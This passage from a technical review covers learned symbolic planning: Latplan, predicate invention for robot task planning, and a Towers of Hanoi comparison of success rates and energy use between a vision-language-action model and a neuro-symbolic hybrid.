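3. To work out the effects, the network converts each 0 into a negative number and each 1 into a positive one, adds a fixed list of numbers that belongs to action 7, and applies the cutoff. For example, (1, −1, 1, −1) + (0, 3, −3, 0) = (1, 2, −2, −1), which gives 1100.
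4. A mirror-image network does the same backwards in time and recovers 1010 from 1100. Whatever it sets on the way back must have been true before the move, so these are the preconditions.
5. A program writes the result as PDDL:

```
(:action a7
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (z2) (not (z1)))
  :effect (and (z1) (not (z2))))
```

6. The encoder converts the user's start and goal images into strings, and Fast Downward, a standard planner, searches for a sequence of actions between them.
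7. If the plan uses action 7 in state 1010, the next state is 1100, and the decoder draws it as a board with tile 4 one square higher.

The third stage makes the PDDL possible. The list of numbers depends only on the action, not on the current state, so an action always turns a given bit on, always turns it off, or always leaves it alone. Classical planners need this add-and-delete rule. The 2017 network had no such restriction and could learn effects that depended on the state in complicated ways. An attempt to translate these effects into PDDL produced files too large for modern planners.

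### The first experiments

Asai and Fukunaga first gave Latplan every legal move and made each one a separate PDDL action. It solved 8-puzzles that need 31 moves, the most that any position requires, and four-disk Towers of Hanoi in the minimum 15 moves. A run could take four hours, most of it preparation, but the search took only a few seconds. These runs showed that the bits hold enough information for planning, but not that Latplan can learn a puzzle's rules, because it already had every move.

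In a harder test, Latplan had only 20,000 moves to learn from, about 2% of those in the 8-puzzle. It also had to learn which moves are impossible, although no image pair shows an impossible move. The researchers had the network generate candidate moves, some legal and some not, and trained a classifier to tell known legal moves from this mixture. This version produced no PDDL, so they used their own search program. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100 within three minutes, for starting positions 7 or 14 random steps from the goal. In LightsOut, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. The twisted version distorts the picture with a swirl.

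| Puzzle | 7 steps | 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, handwritten digits | 72 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, photograph of a mandrill | 100 | 9 |
| 8-puzzle, photograph of a spider | 94 | 29 |
| LightsOut | 100 | 59 |
| Twisted LightsOut | 96 | 75 |

The failures were timeouts. The search had to run several neural networks for every state it considered, which made it too slow to find most longer plans.

### The 2021 results

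Writing the model as PDDL removed that bottleneck because the planner no longer has to call the networks during its search. Asai and colleagues added a 15-puzzle made from a photograph, a blocks world with four blocks, and Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse and can get them permanently stuck. Each row of the table covers 40 problems, with a ten-minute limit per problem, using the best of four planner settings. A separate program for each puzzle checked whether plans were valid, meaning that their pictures show only legal moves.

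| Puzzle | Plans found | Valid | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Twisted LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15-puzzle, photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| 8-puzzle, digits | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, digits, random goals | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 270 | 256 | 167 |

Latplan solved 91% of the problems, and 95% of the plans it found were valid. The other 14 plans were correct according to the learned PDDL model but didn't work in the actual puzzle. This difference between the model and the puzzle also explains why few of the 8-puzzle plans were the shortest possible, since this planner setting guarantees the shortest plan only within the model it receives.

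These figures are best cases, because the researchers trained 30 configurations for each puzzle and reported the one that produced the most valid plans on these same problems. Training one configuration took between two and fifteen hours on a graphics processor. The blocks world and Sokoban results are also weak evidence of generalisation, because the 40,000 images for each outnumber the puzzle's possible states. The 8-puzzle is a better test, since Latplan was trained on only about 5,000 of the puzzle's 967,680 possible moves.

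Much of the improvement came from the backwards network. Without it, the system inferred an action's preconditions from the bits that had the same value each time the action occurred. Adding the network raised the number of problems solved from 1 to 33 for blocks and from 14 to 39 for Sokoban, but valid plans for the photographic 15-puzzle fell from 40 to 32.

Standard heuristics also worked on the learned models, though they did not always save time. The best, merge-and-shrink, estimates distances from a simplified map of the states, and it cut search time roughly tenfold compared with blind search. Another, LM-cut, ignores deletions much as FF does. It reduced the number of states the planner had to examine, but each estimate took so long that the search was often slower overall.

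Latplan did badly on a version of Towers of Hanoi with four disks and four pegs, even though the puzzle has only 256 states and is trivial for a planner that already has the symbols. One likely reason is that the smallest disk rarely appears near the top of the image, so the autoencoder, which has to supply the symbols, had few examples of it there.

Other limits come from the kind of symbols Latplan learns. They describe whole pictures and have no variables for objects, so adding one block to the blocks world means training again from scratch. The goal has to be a complete image, so a user can't ask for just the first three tiles to be in place. Latplan would also fail on an 8-puzzle whose digits were rotated or in very different handwriting. It outputs only pictures and has no skills to carry out the moves.

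### Symbols without names

The plan is easy to read. Anyone who knows the puzzle can look through the pictures and spot an illegal move, such as one that makes a tile appear twice, without knowing about bits or PDDL.

The domain model is explicit, and a person can open the file, but it is much larger than one written by hand. The 8-puzzle model uses 225 bits and has 1,665 actions, with an average of about 59 preconditions and 59 effects each. A person could cover every slide of every tile with 192 actions, or use variables and write only four operators, one for each direction. The blocks world model has 2,366 actions, where the usual hand-written version has four. The Sokoban model has 47,495, because many learned actions flipped a bit whatever its value. PDDL effects can't express this directly, so the program had to split those actions into many copies.

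Shortening the file wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that nobody knows what `z16` stands for. The network learned bits that help it rebuild images and predict moves, and one bit may respond to a mixture of several tiles' positions that has no name. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that people can't interpret the states, so they added the decoded pictures. Someone who sees an impossible move in the pictures knows that the model contains an error, but has little chance of finding and correcting the faulty precondition. A programmer could do that in SDRL, the game-playing system with hand-written rules.

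So Latplan addresses the complaint about planning much better than the one about opacity. It works out the whole sequence of moves before making the first one, so it is clearly not reactive. But the reasons for each step are expressed in symbols that are nearly as hard to understand as the weights they came from.

### Finding symbols in a map of states

Asking for separate bits may itself be the problem. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) starts from a graph whose dots are states and whose arrows are possible actions. The dots don't show what the states look like, and the arrows have at most a rough label, such as "pick up" or "drop". The task is to find a small set of predicates and operators, with variables, that would generate exactly this graph.

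Their program first fixes the size of the model, such as the number of predicates and how many objects each one involves. It then expresses as a logical formula the requirement that the model reproduce the graph. A SAT solver, which searches for a way to make the formula true, either finds a model or shows that none of that size exists. For Towers of Hanoi with three disks, the graph has 27 states and 78 arrows, and the formula has about 3.3 million clauses. The researchers tried 639 sizes, a tenth of those within their limits. Only one gave a model, which the solver found in 1,692 seconds.

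That model has a single operator, which lets a disk d move from x to y if nothing is on d or y, d is on x, and x and y are both bigger than d. Apart from a few redundant conditions, this is how a person would explain the game, with pegs treated as very large disks. The model also passed tests on a puzzle with four disks and another with four pegs.

Bonet and Geffner worked out what the program's symbols meant and gave them names such as "clear" and "bigger". They could do this because there were so few. But a compact set of symbols doesn't always match familiar ideas. In the blocks world, one learned predicate means "x is not on the table" when x and y are the same block and "x is not on y" when they differ. Combining the two meanings saves a predicate but makes the rules harder to follow.

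Bonet and Geffner had first tried to learn plain true-or-false variables, as Latplan does, and got codes that used very few bits but meant nothing to a person. Adding variables for objects fixed this, because the same predicates and operators then had to work for every disk. Their explanation fits Latplan's results well, but they began with a complete, error-free graph in which every state was already identified. Latplan has to recognise from pixels when two images show the same state, which causes much of its difficulty.

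### Named concepts from the start

Another way to get readable symbols is to choose them before training. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (October 2026) do this with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after each action. People supply the concepts, such as "agent", "wall" and "lava" for each square of a grid, and a complete set of rules for how they change. Only the network that recognises the concepts in images has to be trained.

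Nobody has to label the squares. Each training run comes with a few yes-or-no facts about the whole run, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and the network learns the rest from the rules. For example, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the square to its right must be a wall. The network could also satisfy that rule by never detecting an agent. To prevent this, the training program lets the rule change the network's output for "wall" but not for "agent".

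The system gives every possible action at every step a degree between 0 and 1, applies the rules in graded form, and repeatedly adjusts the degrees to make "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible. It does this without a classical planner. The researchers compared it with LeWorldModel, a purely neural world model that learned the rules from data.

| Test | Named concepts | LeWorldModel |
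|---|---|---|
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest plan | 100% | 3.6% |
| Two rooms, door opening and closing at every step | 94.9% | 7.2% |

In Ice Slider, the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge of the grid. LeWorldModel had the advantage of receiving a reward signal at every step and a new view of the scene after every five actions, while Andreoni and colleagues' system planned everything from the first image. But LeWorldModel had not been trained on doors that open and close, whereas the other system was given the new door rules. The large gaps between the two therefore mostly show the value of correct rules. A comparison with NeSy-MM, another neuro-symbolic system, is more informative about the learning method because both systems had the same concepts, rules and labels. NeSy-MM learned to recognise only some of the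 concepts, while the new system recognised nearly all of them almost perfectly, even with 50 training runs.

A person can read this model at every imagined step, including which square the agent is in and whether the door is open. The researchers also compared the network's output with the true state of each square, which is better evidence that the names fit than a designer's assurance. But people wrote most of the readable part of the model. The learned part is an ordinary opaque network, and the method assumes complete rules for a world that is fully visible and predictable. Andreoni and colleagues warn that with less complete rules, a network may satisfy them while attaching the names to the wrong things.

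## Robots that learn the predicates they plan with

Latplan outputs its plan as a series of images and does not carry it out physically. A robot that unstacks a block also has to choose a grip, an angle and a spot on the table, each from infinitely many options. In task and motion planning, a symbolic planner picks the steps, and a lower level searches for the grasps, positions and paths that make each step physically possible. Engineers have traditionally written the predicates for these systems by hand, but several research groups have tried to have robots learn them.

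### Planning at two levels

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, use two nested searches. The outer search uses predicates and operators to produce a symbolic plan, and the inner search goes through that plan one step at a time. Each operator has a sampler, a pair of small neural networks that suggests the numbers a skill needs, such as the angle of the grip. The program simulates the skill with those numbers and checks whether the result matches the symbolic state the plan predicts. If it doesn't, the program draws new numbers. After a set number of failures, ten in most of the experiments, it goes back one step and changes the numbers there. If it runs out of options at the first step, it drops the plan and gets another from the outer search.

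In one test environment, a robot paints objects and puts them in a box or on a shelf. An object fits into the box only if the robot holds it from above, and onto the shelf only if it holds it from the side. Suppose no predicate records the grip. Then "Pick up the object, then place it on the shelf" is a valid symbolic plan. If the sampler draws a grip from above, the pick succeeds but every attempt to place the object fails. After the tenth failure, the search returns to the first step and draws another grip. Once it draws one from the side, the placement works.

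Other failures don't depend on the grip. If another block sits on top of the one the robot needs, and no predicate represents this, picking fails at every angle and only a different symbolic plan can help.

### Which symbols a robot needs

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) worked out which symbols a robot needs to plan with a fixed set of skills. Each symbol names a set of physical states. For every skill, the robot needs symbols for the states in which the skill can start and the states in which it can end. They proved that these sets are "necessary and sufficient" for planning when actions have predictable results.

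The argument runs as follows. Let Z₀ be the set of states the robot might start in, and let Zᵢ be the set it might be in after step i. A plan is certain to be executable if, at every step,

Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Pre(oᵢ)

where Pre(oᵢ) is the set of states in which skill oᵢ can start. Checking this requires the starting sets and the resulting sets, and nothing else. A block's colour, for example, needs no symbol unless some skill works differently on blocks of different colours.

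An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, concluded that this "eliminates the symbol design problem", since the skills themselves determine the symbols. A robot still has to learn the sets from data. *Learning Portable Representations* also points out that symbols learned this way are specific to the task and don't generalise. This kind of guarantee also requires symbols that capture every physical detail a skill depends on. Silver and colleagues' symbols can leave out some of these details because they only have to guide the lower-level search, which can catch the mistakes.

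### Inventing predicates from demonstrations

Silver's system starts with the few predicates needed to state a goal, such as `On` and `OnTable`, and with 50 to 200 demonstrations of solved tasks. It works from numbers describing each object, such as its position, rather than from images.

A small grammar generates candidate predicates. The simplest compare one number with a cutoff, such as "this block's height is at most half of its range". The grammar can also negate a candidate or extend it to all objects, so `On` can become "no block is on this one". The program lists 200 candidates, simplest first, and leaves out any that are true in exactly the same recorded states as an earlier one.

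The aim is to find the set of predicates with which the robot plans fastest. Measuring this directly would mean training new samplers and running both searches for every set. The program instead learns operators for the set, which is quick, and runs only the outer search on the demonstrated tasks. It then estimates the chance that a symbolic plan would work physically from its length:

P(works) = (1 − ε) · ε^|n − n*|

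Here n is the number of steps in the plan, n* is the number in the demonstration, and ε is 0.00001. The demonstrations are close to the shortest possible, so a much shorter plan is probably missing something. The estimated planning effort combines these chances with the number of states the search generated and a fixed amount for the inner search. If no plan is likely to work, the estimate is close to a large penalty.

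The program repeatedly adds the candidate that most reduces the estimated effort, and stops when none reduces it further. In one blocks task, the goal is to put b2 on b3 and b1 on b2, but b4 starts on top of b2. If nothing else is in the way, a working plan has six steps.

| Predicates | Steps in the plan | Estimated chance | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal predicates only | 2 | 10⁻²⁰ | The robot stacks blocks it never picked up |
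| + "held" | 4 | 10⁻¹⁰ | b4 is still on b2 |
| + "nothing above" | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | The robot picks up b2 while holding b4 |
| + "hand empty" | 6 | nearly 1 | Nothing |

To learn operators, the program groups recorded moves that used the same skill and changed the same predicates. Those changes become the operator's effects, and whatever was true before every move in the group becomes its precondition. If the robot lifts a purple block off one block and a red block off another, the precondition includes "x is on y", which was true both times, but not the lifted block's colour, which differed.

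### Results against neural networks

Silver's team compared the system with a graph neural network, which takes objects and their relations as input. They trained the network to imitate the same demonstrations. One version acted directly. Another used the simulator to try out many sequences of actions before choosing one. The test tasks generally had more objects or harder goals than the demonstrations, and each had a ten-second limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

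| Environment | Learned predicates | Hand-written predicates | Network with simulator | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place on a line | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 15.2 |
| Blocks | 98.4 | 98.6 | 27.8 | 35.4 |
| Painting | 100.0 | 99.6 | 59.2 | 0.6 |
| Tools | 96.8 | 100.0 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

The networks improved when they had about ten times as much data, so the gap mainly shows how much the predicates help when demonstrations are scarce. The second level also mattered in the Tools environment, where the robot fastens screws, nails and bolts, and where the grammar can't express some of the physical constraints. When the system tried only the first symbolic plan for each task, its success rate fell from 96.8% to 42.8% in Tools but hardly changed in the other three environments.

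Scoring predicates by planning effort worked better than the common earlier approach of scoring them by how accurately they predict the next symbolic state. Planning with predicates chosen for accuracy solved only 19% of the Blocks tasks and none of the Painting tasks. In Blocks, "held" and the goal predicates were enough to predict every recorded move, so the accuracy-based method left out "hand empty", which the planner needs.

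The learned predicates sometimes improved on the hand-written ones. In the pick-and-place environment, the system invented the predicate "this block is not on any target" and made it a precondition for picking. The planner no longer considered moving blocks already in place, and planning took about a seventh of the time.

However, learning took roughly three to five hours on average in the three harder environments, compared with less than ten minutes when people supplied the predicates. The experiments show that a program can recover useful predicates from good examples, but those examples came from a planner that already had a working set of hand-written predicates.

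### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) does without the demonstrations and the fixed grammar. The robot attempts practice tasks with almost empty operators and records which skills succeed and which fail. A vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text, uses these records to propose predicates as short Python programs with English names. A program can read the robot's sensors, query the VLM about part of the camera image, or combine other predicates. For example, `Holding` first checks whether the gripper is open. If it isn't, the program queries the VLM about whether the robot is holding the block.

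Many proposed predicates are useless, so a search keeps a small set that separates the situations in which a skill worked from those in which it failed. Once the robot has solved enough tasks, the search switches to Silver's planning score. In one run on a coffee-making task, the number of failed plans fell from 800 to zero after eight rounds, and the robot had kept 9 of the 46 proposed predicates.

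The tests covered five simulated environments. In Cover Heavy, some blocks are too heavy to lift, and in Balance, a machine starts only when two plates hold equal numbers of blocks. The table again gives the percentage of tasks solved. In the "object features" version, the VLM wrote predicates without access to images or to other predicates.

| Environment | VisualPredicator | Object features | Hand-written predicates |
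|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blocks | 96.0 | 7.2 | 94.0 |
| Cover Heavy | 97.0 | 46.0 | 100.0 |
| Coffee | 65.3 | 68.0 | 99.3 |
| Balance | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

Liang and colleagues call these solve rates "near-perfect", which is true of every environment except Coffee. The 7.2% in Blocks is also weak evidence for the value of images, because Silver's system solved 98.4% of a similar set of tasks from object features alone. Liang's team suspect that long lists of numbers overwhelmed the VLM. VisualPredicator took over four minutes on average to plan a Blocks task, because its combined predicates didn't work with the planner's usual heuristic.

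The VLM's main weakness was reading the images. It sensibly proposed `IsWood` and `IsMetal` to tell light blocks from heavy ones, but it couldn't apply them reliably to the simulator's crude graphics. It also had trouble with white and black blocks, and the researchers ended up using green and red ones. In Coffee, it couldn't tell whether the jug was full, so they supplied that predicate themselves. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

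Later systems changed different parts of this design. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) also uses a VLM to evaluate predicates on images, but its planner doesn't need the precise simulator that Silver's inner search relies on. *ExoPredicator* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose predicates and a planning score to select among them, though it simplifies the perception problem. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) learns what each predicate responds to before selecting a set, whereas the earlier methods fix each definition in advance with a program or a ready-made model.

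### Checking symbolic plans with a learned model

In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) train both levels of a planner on a robot's random actions. A simulated arm made 160,000 moves with large and small blocks on a tabletop. One network learned to predict how each move shifts the blocks, using a middle layer whose values are pushed towards 0 or 1, much as in Latplan. These bits describe single objects and relations between pairs of objects. A second network, with the same structure but without the push towards 0 or 1, learned to predict the shifts more precisely.

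The same symbolic state can cover many different physical arrangements, so one action can have several outcomes. The program counts how often each outcome occurred and uses the frequencies as probabilities. Planning then has four stages:

1. The program creates 100 PDDL models, choosing one outcome for each operator at random according to its probability.
2. Fast Downward, the planner Latplan also used, looks for a plan in each model. The program ranks the plans by how often they appear.
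3. The second network predicts where the blocks would end up under each plan. The program accepts the first plan whose predicted result is within 7 cm of the goal.
4. If no plan passes, the program searches directly over predicted block positions, without symbols.

In one example, the most frequent plan would have left a pink block out of line. The second network predicted this, and the program moved on to the next plan, which worked. Overall, 94.2% of the plans that passed the check succeeded when the arm carried them out, and 90.9% of those that failed the check would have failed.

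The researchers created each goal by applying one to five random actions to a starting scene. The table shows the percentage of goals reached, and its last two columns are based on fewer problems.

| Actions | Most frequent outcome only | Sampled outcomes | Both levels | Both levels, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.6 | 54.9 | 82 | 91 |
| 3 | 33.6 | 43.9 | 74 | 85 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 35.7 | 67 | 80 |
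| 5 | 22.3 | 28.9 | 60 | 72 |

Symbols alone therefore did poorly on longer tasks. The full system did about as well as continuous search alone, with no statistically significant difference, so the symbols mainly saved time. Planning took an average of 0.83 seconds instead of 0.96 with two blocks, and 4.75 instead of 8.58 with four, though the four-block times varied widely.

Nearly all of this saving came from the roughly 60% of problems, mostly the easier ones, that the symbolic level solved. It solved them in 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 for continuous search. On the rest, the system was about a tenth of a second slower than continuous search because it had tried the symbolic level first.

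### Planning among hundreds of objects

Symbolic planning becomes slow when a scene contains many objects. Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026) address this with iFlax in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*. People supply iFlax's predicates, operators and skills, and it learns only which objects matter. A network scores every object. The planner starts with the objects named in the goal and adds the highest-scoring ones until it finds a plan. If the search stalls, three recovery methods run in parallel. One adds objects that may be missing, another rebuilds the set of objects from a simplified version of the task, and the third undoes the last expansion and adds objects one at a time.

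Earlier systems trained the network on plans found with all objects present. iFlax trains it on plans found among the objects that the network itself selected, which is the situation it faces in use. (Du's team call this training "bilevel" too, but they mean one optimisation problem nested inside another, not a symbolic level above a physical one.)

The hardest maze tasks have about 360 symbolic objects, including locations, and a 40-second time limit. The standard planner LAMA solved none of them. iFlax failed on 6.8%, compared with 39.3% for the previous version of the system, Flax. On a harder variant of Sokoban, iFlax still failed on 35.3% of tasks.

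iFlax also ran on a real four-legged robot with an arm, which moved boxes, bottles and containers in an office and a warehouse. One plan had 51 skills. These were demonstrations, with no reported success rate over repeated trials. iFlax keeps task and motion planning separate, so the symbolic planner may choose a step that the arm can't perform.

### What people still supply

All these systems start with skills that somebody has already built. In separate work, Silver's group had learned skills from demonstrations, but that method needed the predicates in advance. A robot that starts with neither skills nor predicates has to learn both at once, because the useful predicates depend on what its skills can do.

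The systems also need very different amounts of experience. Silver's system used up to 200 demonstrations, and a method from Tufts University also learns from demonstrations of stacking. VisualPredicator needed only 5 to 20 practice tasks, but it relied on a VLM trained on vast amounts of other data. Dogangun's robot needed no teacher but made 160,000 moves in a world with at most four blocks. Its designers say that random exploration still missed rare moves that longer plans require.

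### Which predicates a person could read

Silver's system labels its predicates P1, P2 and so on, but each has a short formula. In one run on Blocks, P4 means that the gripper's fingers are open, and P2 means that no block is on top of this one. The predicate that serves as "held" is true when the block's height is above 0.875. This works because the robot lifts blocks higher than the towers in its tasks, but a block at rest on a tall enough tower would also count as held. A reader can predict that mistake from the formula but not from the label "held".

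A readable model can also reveal coincidences in the training data. In one model learned for Tools, the operators for fastening a bolt require that no screw has been fastened yet, although the environment has no such rule. The condition probably held in every relevant demonstration, so the program made it a precondition. An engineer could find and delete it, though the models for this environment average 27 predicates and 18 operators.

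VisualPredicator's English names make its models easier to follow, and anyone who knows Python can check how `BlocksDistributedEvenly` counts the blocks on each plate. But many of its predicates end by querying a VLM, which is itself opaque. The VLM's errors show up in the operators. One coffee model has four versions of pouring, and in one version of switching on the machine, the jug stops being in the machine. A name can also be accurate and still leave out why the predicate matters. In Cover Heavy, the robot may pick up a block only if `IsBlack` is true, because the black blocks happen to weigh less.

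Dogangun's bits have no names or formulas, but a person can look at the predicted positions of the blocks after each action to see whether the plan leads to the goal. When the system falls back on continuous search, a person can inspect only the predicted positions, because no symbolic rule produced the plan.

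## A robot puzzle comparison: success and energy use

Robot builders can now skip predicates and operators and train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. They first train it on recordings of robots doing many different jobs, hoping it can then learn a new job from a modest number of examples. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a VLA with a hybrid on one puzzle, measuring how often each succeeded and how much electricity it used.

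The puzzle was Towers of Hanoi, with blocks instead of disks and marked areas instead of pegs. A simulated arm had to move a tower from the left area to the right one, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. With k blocks, the shortest solution takes 2ᵏ − 1 moves, so three blocks need seven moves and four need fifteen. Each move is a pick and a place, so three blocks take 14 steps and four take 30.

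The VLA was π0, an open-weight model from Physical Intelligence. The Tufts University team fine-tuned it with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A script generated 300 practice episodes. Half were complete solutions with three of the four blocks, and half started from a random legal arrangement. The team trained two versions. One always received the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to work out everything else. The other received the steps of an optimal plan one command at a time, such as "Pick the blue block".

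### How the hybrid learns the puzzle

The hybrid builds on a method that Lorang and colleagues published in 2025. It had only 50 demonstrations, each of a single block being picked up and put down, and never saw anyone solve the puzzle. It learns and runs in five stages:

1. Each demonstration comes with the high-level state before it, the state after it and a label assigned by a person. A program joins these into a graph of states and skills. It merges any two states that allow the same labelled actions with equivalent results.
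2. A logic solver looks for predicates and operators that would explain the graph, and writes them as PDDL. Bonet and Geffner recovered the rules of the same puzzle from a graph in much this way.
3. Each operator gets its own skill, divided into smaller controllers that learn when to stop.
4. An object detector, YOLOv8, finds the blocks in two camera images, and a second small model estimates their positions in space.
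5. At run time, a user specifies the starting state and the goal. The planner MetricFF finds a sequence of operators, and the arm runs the skill for each one.

The skills are diffusion policies. In training, a program adds random noise to a movement from a demonstration, say two centimetres to the left, and a network learns to remove the noise, given where the blocks are. To act, the skill starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in several rounds until they form a movement. The network receives the positions of only the objects relevant to the current operator, measured from the gripper. A skill that has learned to pick up a block in one place can therefore do the same in another.

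Adding a fourth block changes only the list of objects the planner receives, because the operators apply to any block. The skills had already handled all four blocks, though never in one tower.

### Success rates

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. A run ended in failure if the arm made no progress for 750 time steps, about twice the length of the longest successful training run.

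| Task | Hybrid | VLA | VLA given optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99.0 | 87.0 | 59.6 |
| Three blocks | 95.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Four blocks, not in training | 78.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Duggan and colleagues report 50 episodes for every value. That can't be exactly right for the hybrid's 95% success rate, which would mean 47.5 solved puzzles, but the gap in success rates is far too large to be chance.

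As the last column shows, the version of π0 given correct plans did worse than the one without them, and never got past the ninth of the 14 steps. This suggests that working out the order of moves was not π0's main problem. Duggan's team trace the VLA's failures mainly to imprecise movement. It often tried again after missing a grasp, but kept failing to reach the right position.

The single-move results show how much imprecision can reduce success. If every move has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of completing n moves is pⁿ. The next table compares this estimate with the observed results, again in percent.

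| System | Three blocks, estimated | Actual | Four blocks, estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 93 | 95 | 86 | 78 |
| VLA | 38 | 34 | 12 | 0 |
| VLA given optimal plans | 3 | 0 | under 0.1 | 0 |

For three blocks, the estimates are close. A robot that fails to execute 13% of its moves correctly will fail most seven-move puzzles even if it always knows the right move. The estimate is crude because π0's errors were not independent. Many runs failed within the first four steps, and most of those that got further went on to finish. Still, the three-block gap could arise without any difference in planning ability.

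At 12%, the VLA should have solved about six of 50 four-block puzzles, but it solved none because it carried out the three-block solution. That solution starts by moving the smallest block to the right-hand area, whereas the four-block puzzle requires moving it to the middle first. The version with optimal plans received the correct command to use the middle area but still headed right, and it completed that step only when it happened to drop the block on the way.

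In that last failure, the network had apparently learned one trajectory so firmly that the instruction hardly affected it, which is a different problem from bad planning or bad aim. Duggan and colleagues didn't expect step-by-step commands to hurt performance, because π0's developers had found them helpful on long tasks. They suggest that each type of command covered too many different movements for the network to learn any of them precisely, while the version with a single command partly memorised the whole solution.

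The comparison also lacks a test that would separate the planner's effect from that of the skills. Besides having a planner, the hybrid gives its skills block positions relative to the gripper, while π0 has to work from pixels. Some of the difference between 99% and 87% on single moves probably comes from those inputs. Symbols also play a part in single moves, because the operator determines which blocks the skill receives. Testing a VLA with the same position estimates, or the hybrid's skills without the planner, would have shown where the advantage comes from.

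### Plans from vision-language models

In a separate test, three vision-language models received pictures of the start and the goal, along with the rules of the puzzle, and had to write a plan. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%. The other two, small open models called Qwen (7 billion weights) and PaliGemma (3 billion), produced no valid plans.

Duggan and colleagues conclude that such models are neither reliable nor energy-efficient planners. The claim about reliability is fair for the models they tested, although GPT-5 dates from 2025. They had no energy figures for GPT-5, which ran on OpenAI's computers, and only assumed that it used far more than the others. The small models used 269 and 29 joules per query, far less than the thousands of joules π0 needed to move the blocks.

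### Energy

The researchers ran everything on one computer with a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) and recorded the power drawn by the GPU and the main processor (CPU).

| | Hybrid | VLA | VLA given optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 34 min | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per single move | 0.12 kJ | 1.59 kJ | 1.41 kJ |
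| Energy per three-block episode | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |
| Energy per four-block episode | 1.44 kJ | 5.77 kJ | 4.96 kJ |

Training the VLA took about 81 times as much energy as training the hybrid. The VLA's training used 68.5 megajoules, or 19 kilowatt-hours, which is a few dollars' worth of electricity.

The VLA's four-block figure is lower than its three-block one because it got stuck early and the run ended. An average over all episodes therefore flatters a system that fails quickly. Dividing by the success rate gives the energy spent for each puzzle actually solved:

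- hybrid, three blocks: 0.83 / 0.95 = 0.87 kJ
- VLA, three blocks: 7.96 / 0.34 = 23.4 kJ

Per solved puzzle, the hybrid used about a twenty-seventh of the VLA's energy, instead of about a tenth. With four blocks, the hybrid used 1.85 kJ per solved puzzle, and the VLA has no figure because it solved none.

These power figures depend on whether an idle GPU is counted. The hybrid runs without the GPU, and the results table lists its GPU power as zero. Its total power is therefore 19.4 watts, compared with 115.2 watts for the VLA. An idle card of this type draws about 25 watts, so a robot that needs the card for something else, or just has one installed, would lose a good part of the saving.

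The university's publicity is less careful than the paper. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the hybrid needs 1% of the VLA's training energy and 5% of its running energy. The first figure is a reasonable rounding of 1.2%. The second doesn't match any row of the table, where the hybrid used 7.5% of the VLA's energy for a single move, 10% for a three-block episode and 25% for a four-block one. The share for each solved three-block puzzle is 3.7%, which is closer to 5%, but the article doesn't explain where its figure comes from. It also relates the result to the power consumption of data centers, although an experiment with one graphics card and a few blocks provides little evidence about that.

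### How far the result extends

The comparison covers one lightly fine-tuned VLA on one simulated task. That task, Towers of Hanoi, also suits a planner unusually well. Unlike folding a shirt, it has actions with predictable results, rules that fit in a sentence, and only 81 legal states even in the four-block version.

The two systems also learned from different information. The VLA had more data, 300 episodes against 50 short demonstrations, and half of its episodes were complete solutions. But only the hybrid received labelled states and a list of the feasible transitions between them. Duggan's team are right that nobody wrote the rules by hand, but the list in effect contains many of them, because illegal moves never appear in it. The user also gives the hybrid its starting state at run time, so it does not have to read the predicates from an image, and its detector only has to find the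 blocks.

In a footnote, the researchers disclose a setting that may have hurt the VLA. The official fine-tuning code converted absolute positions into relative movements by default. Their data already consisted of relative movements, but they left the unnecessary conversion on to stay consistent with the released code. The code's developers have since changed the default. Duggan and colleagues write that turning the conversion off "does not qualitatively alter the performance trends", but they give no numbers. Those numbers would have been useful because π0 failed mainly through imprecise movement, which a badly scaled or shifted movement signal might cause.

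The training-energy comparison also leaves out factors that favor each side. The 68.5 megajoules cover only the fine-tuning and exclude π0's original training, which must have taken far more. But a generalist VLA can use that training for every task it performs, while the hybrid's 0.85 megajoules cover only block stacking. If one round of fine-tuning could teach a VLA 81 tasks that would each need a new hybrid, fine-tuning the VLA would take about as much energy as training the hybrids. The energy used to run the VLA, however, adds up with each episode. After roughly 9,500 three-block episodes, the VLA's extra running energy would exceed its extra fine-tuning energy, and a robot on an assembly line could reach that number in days.

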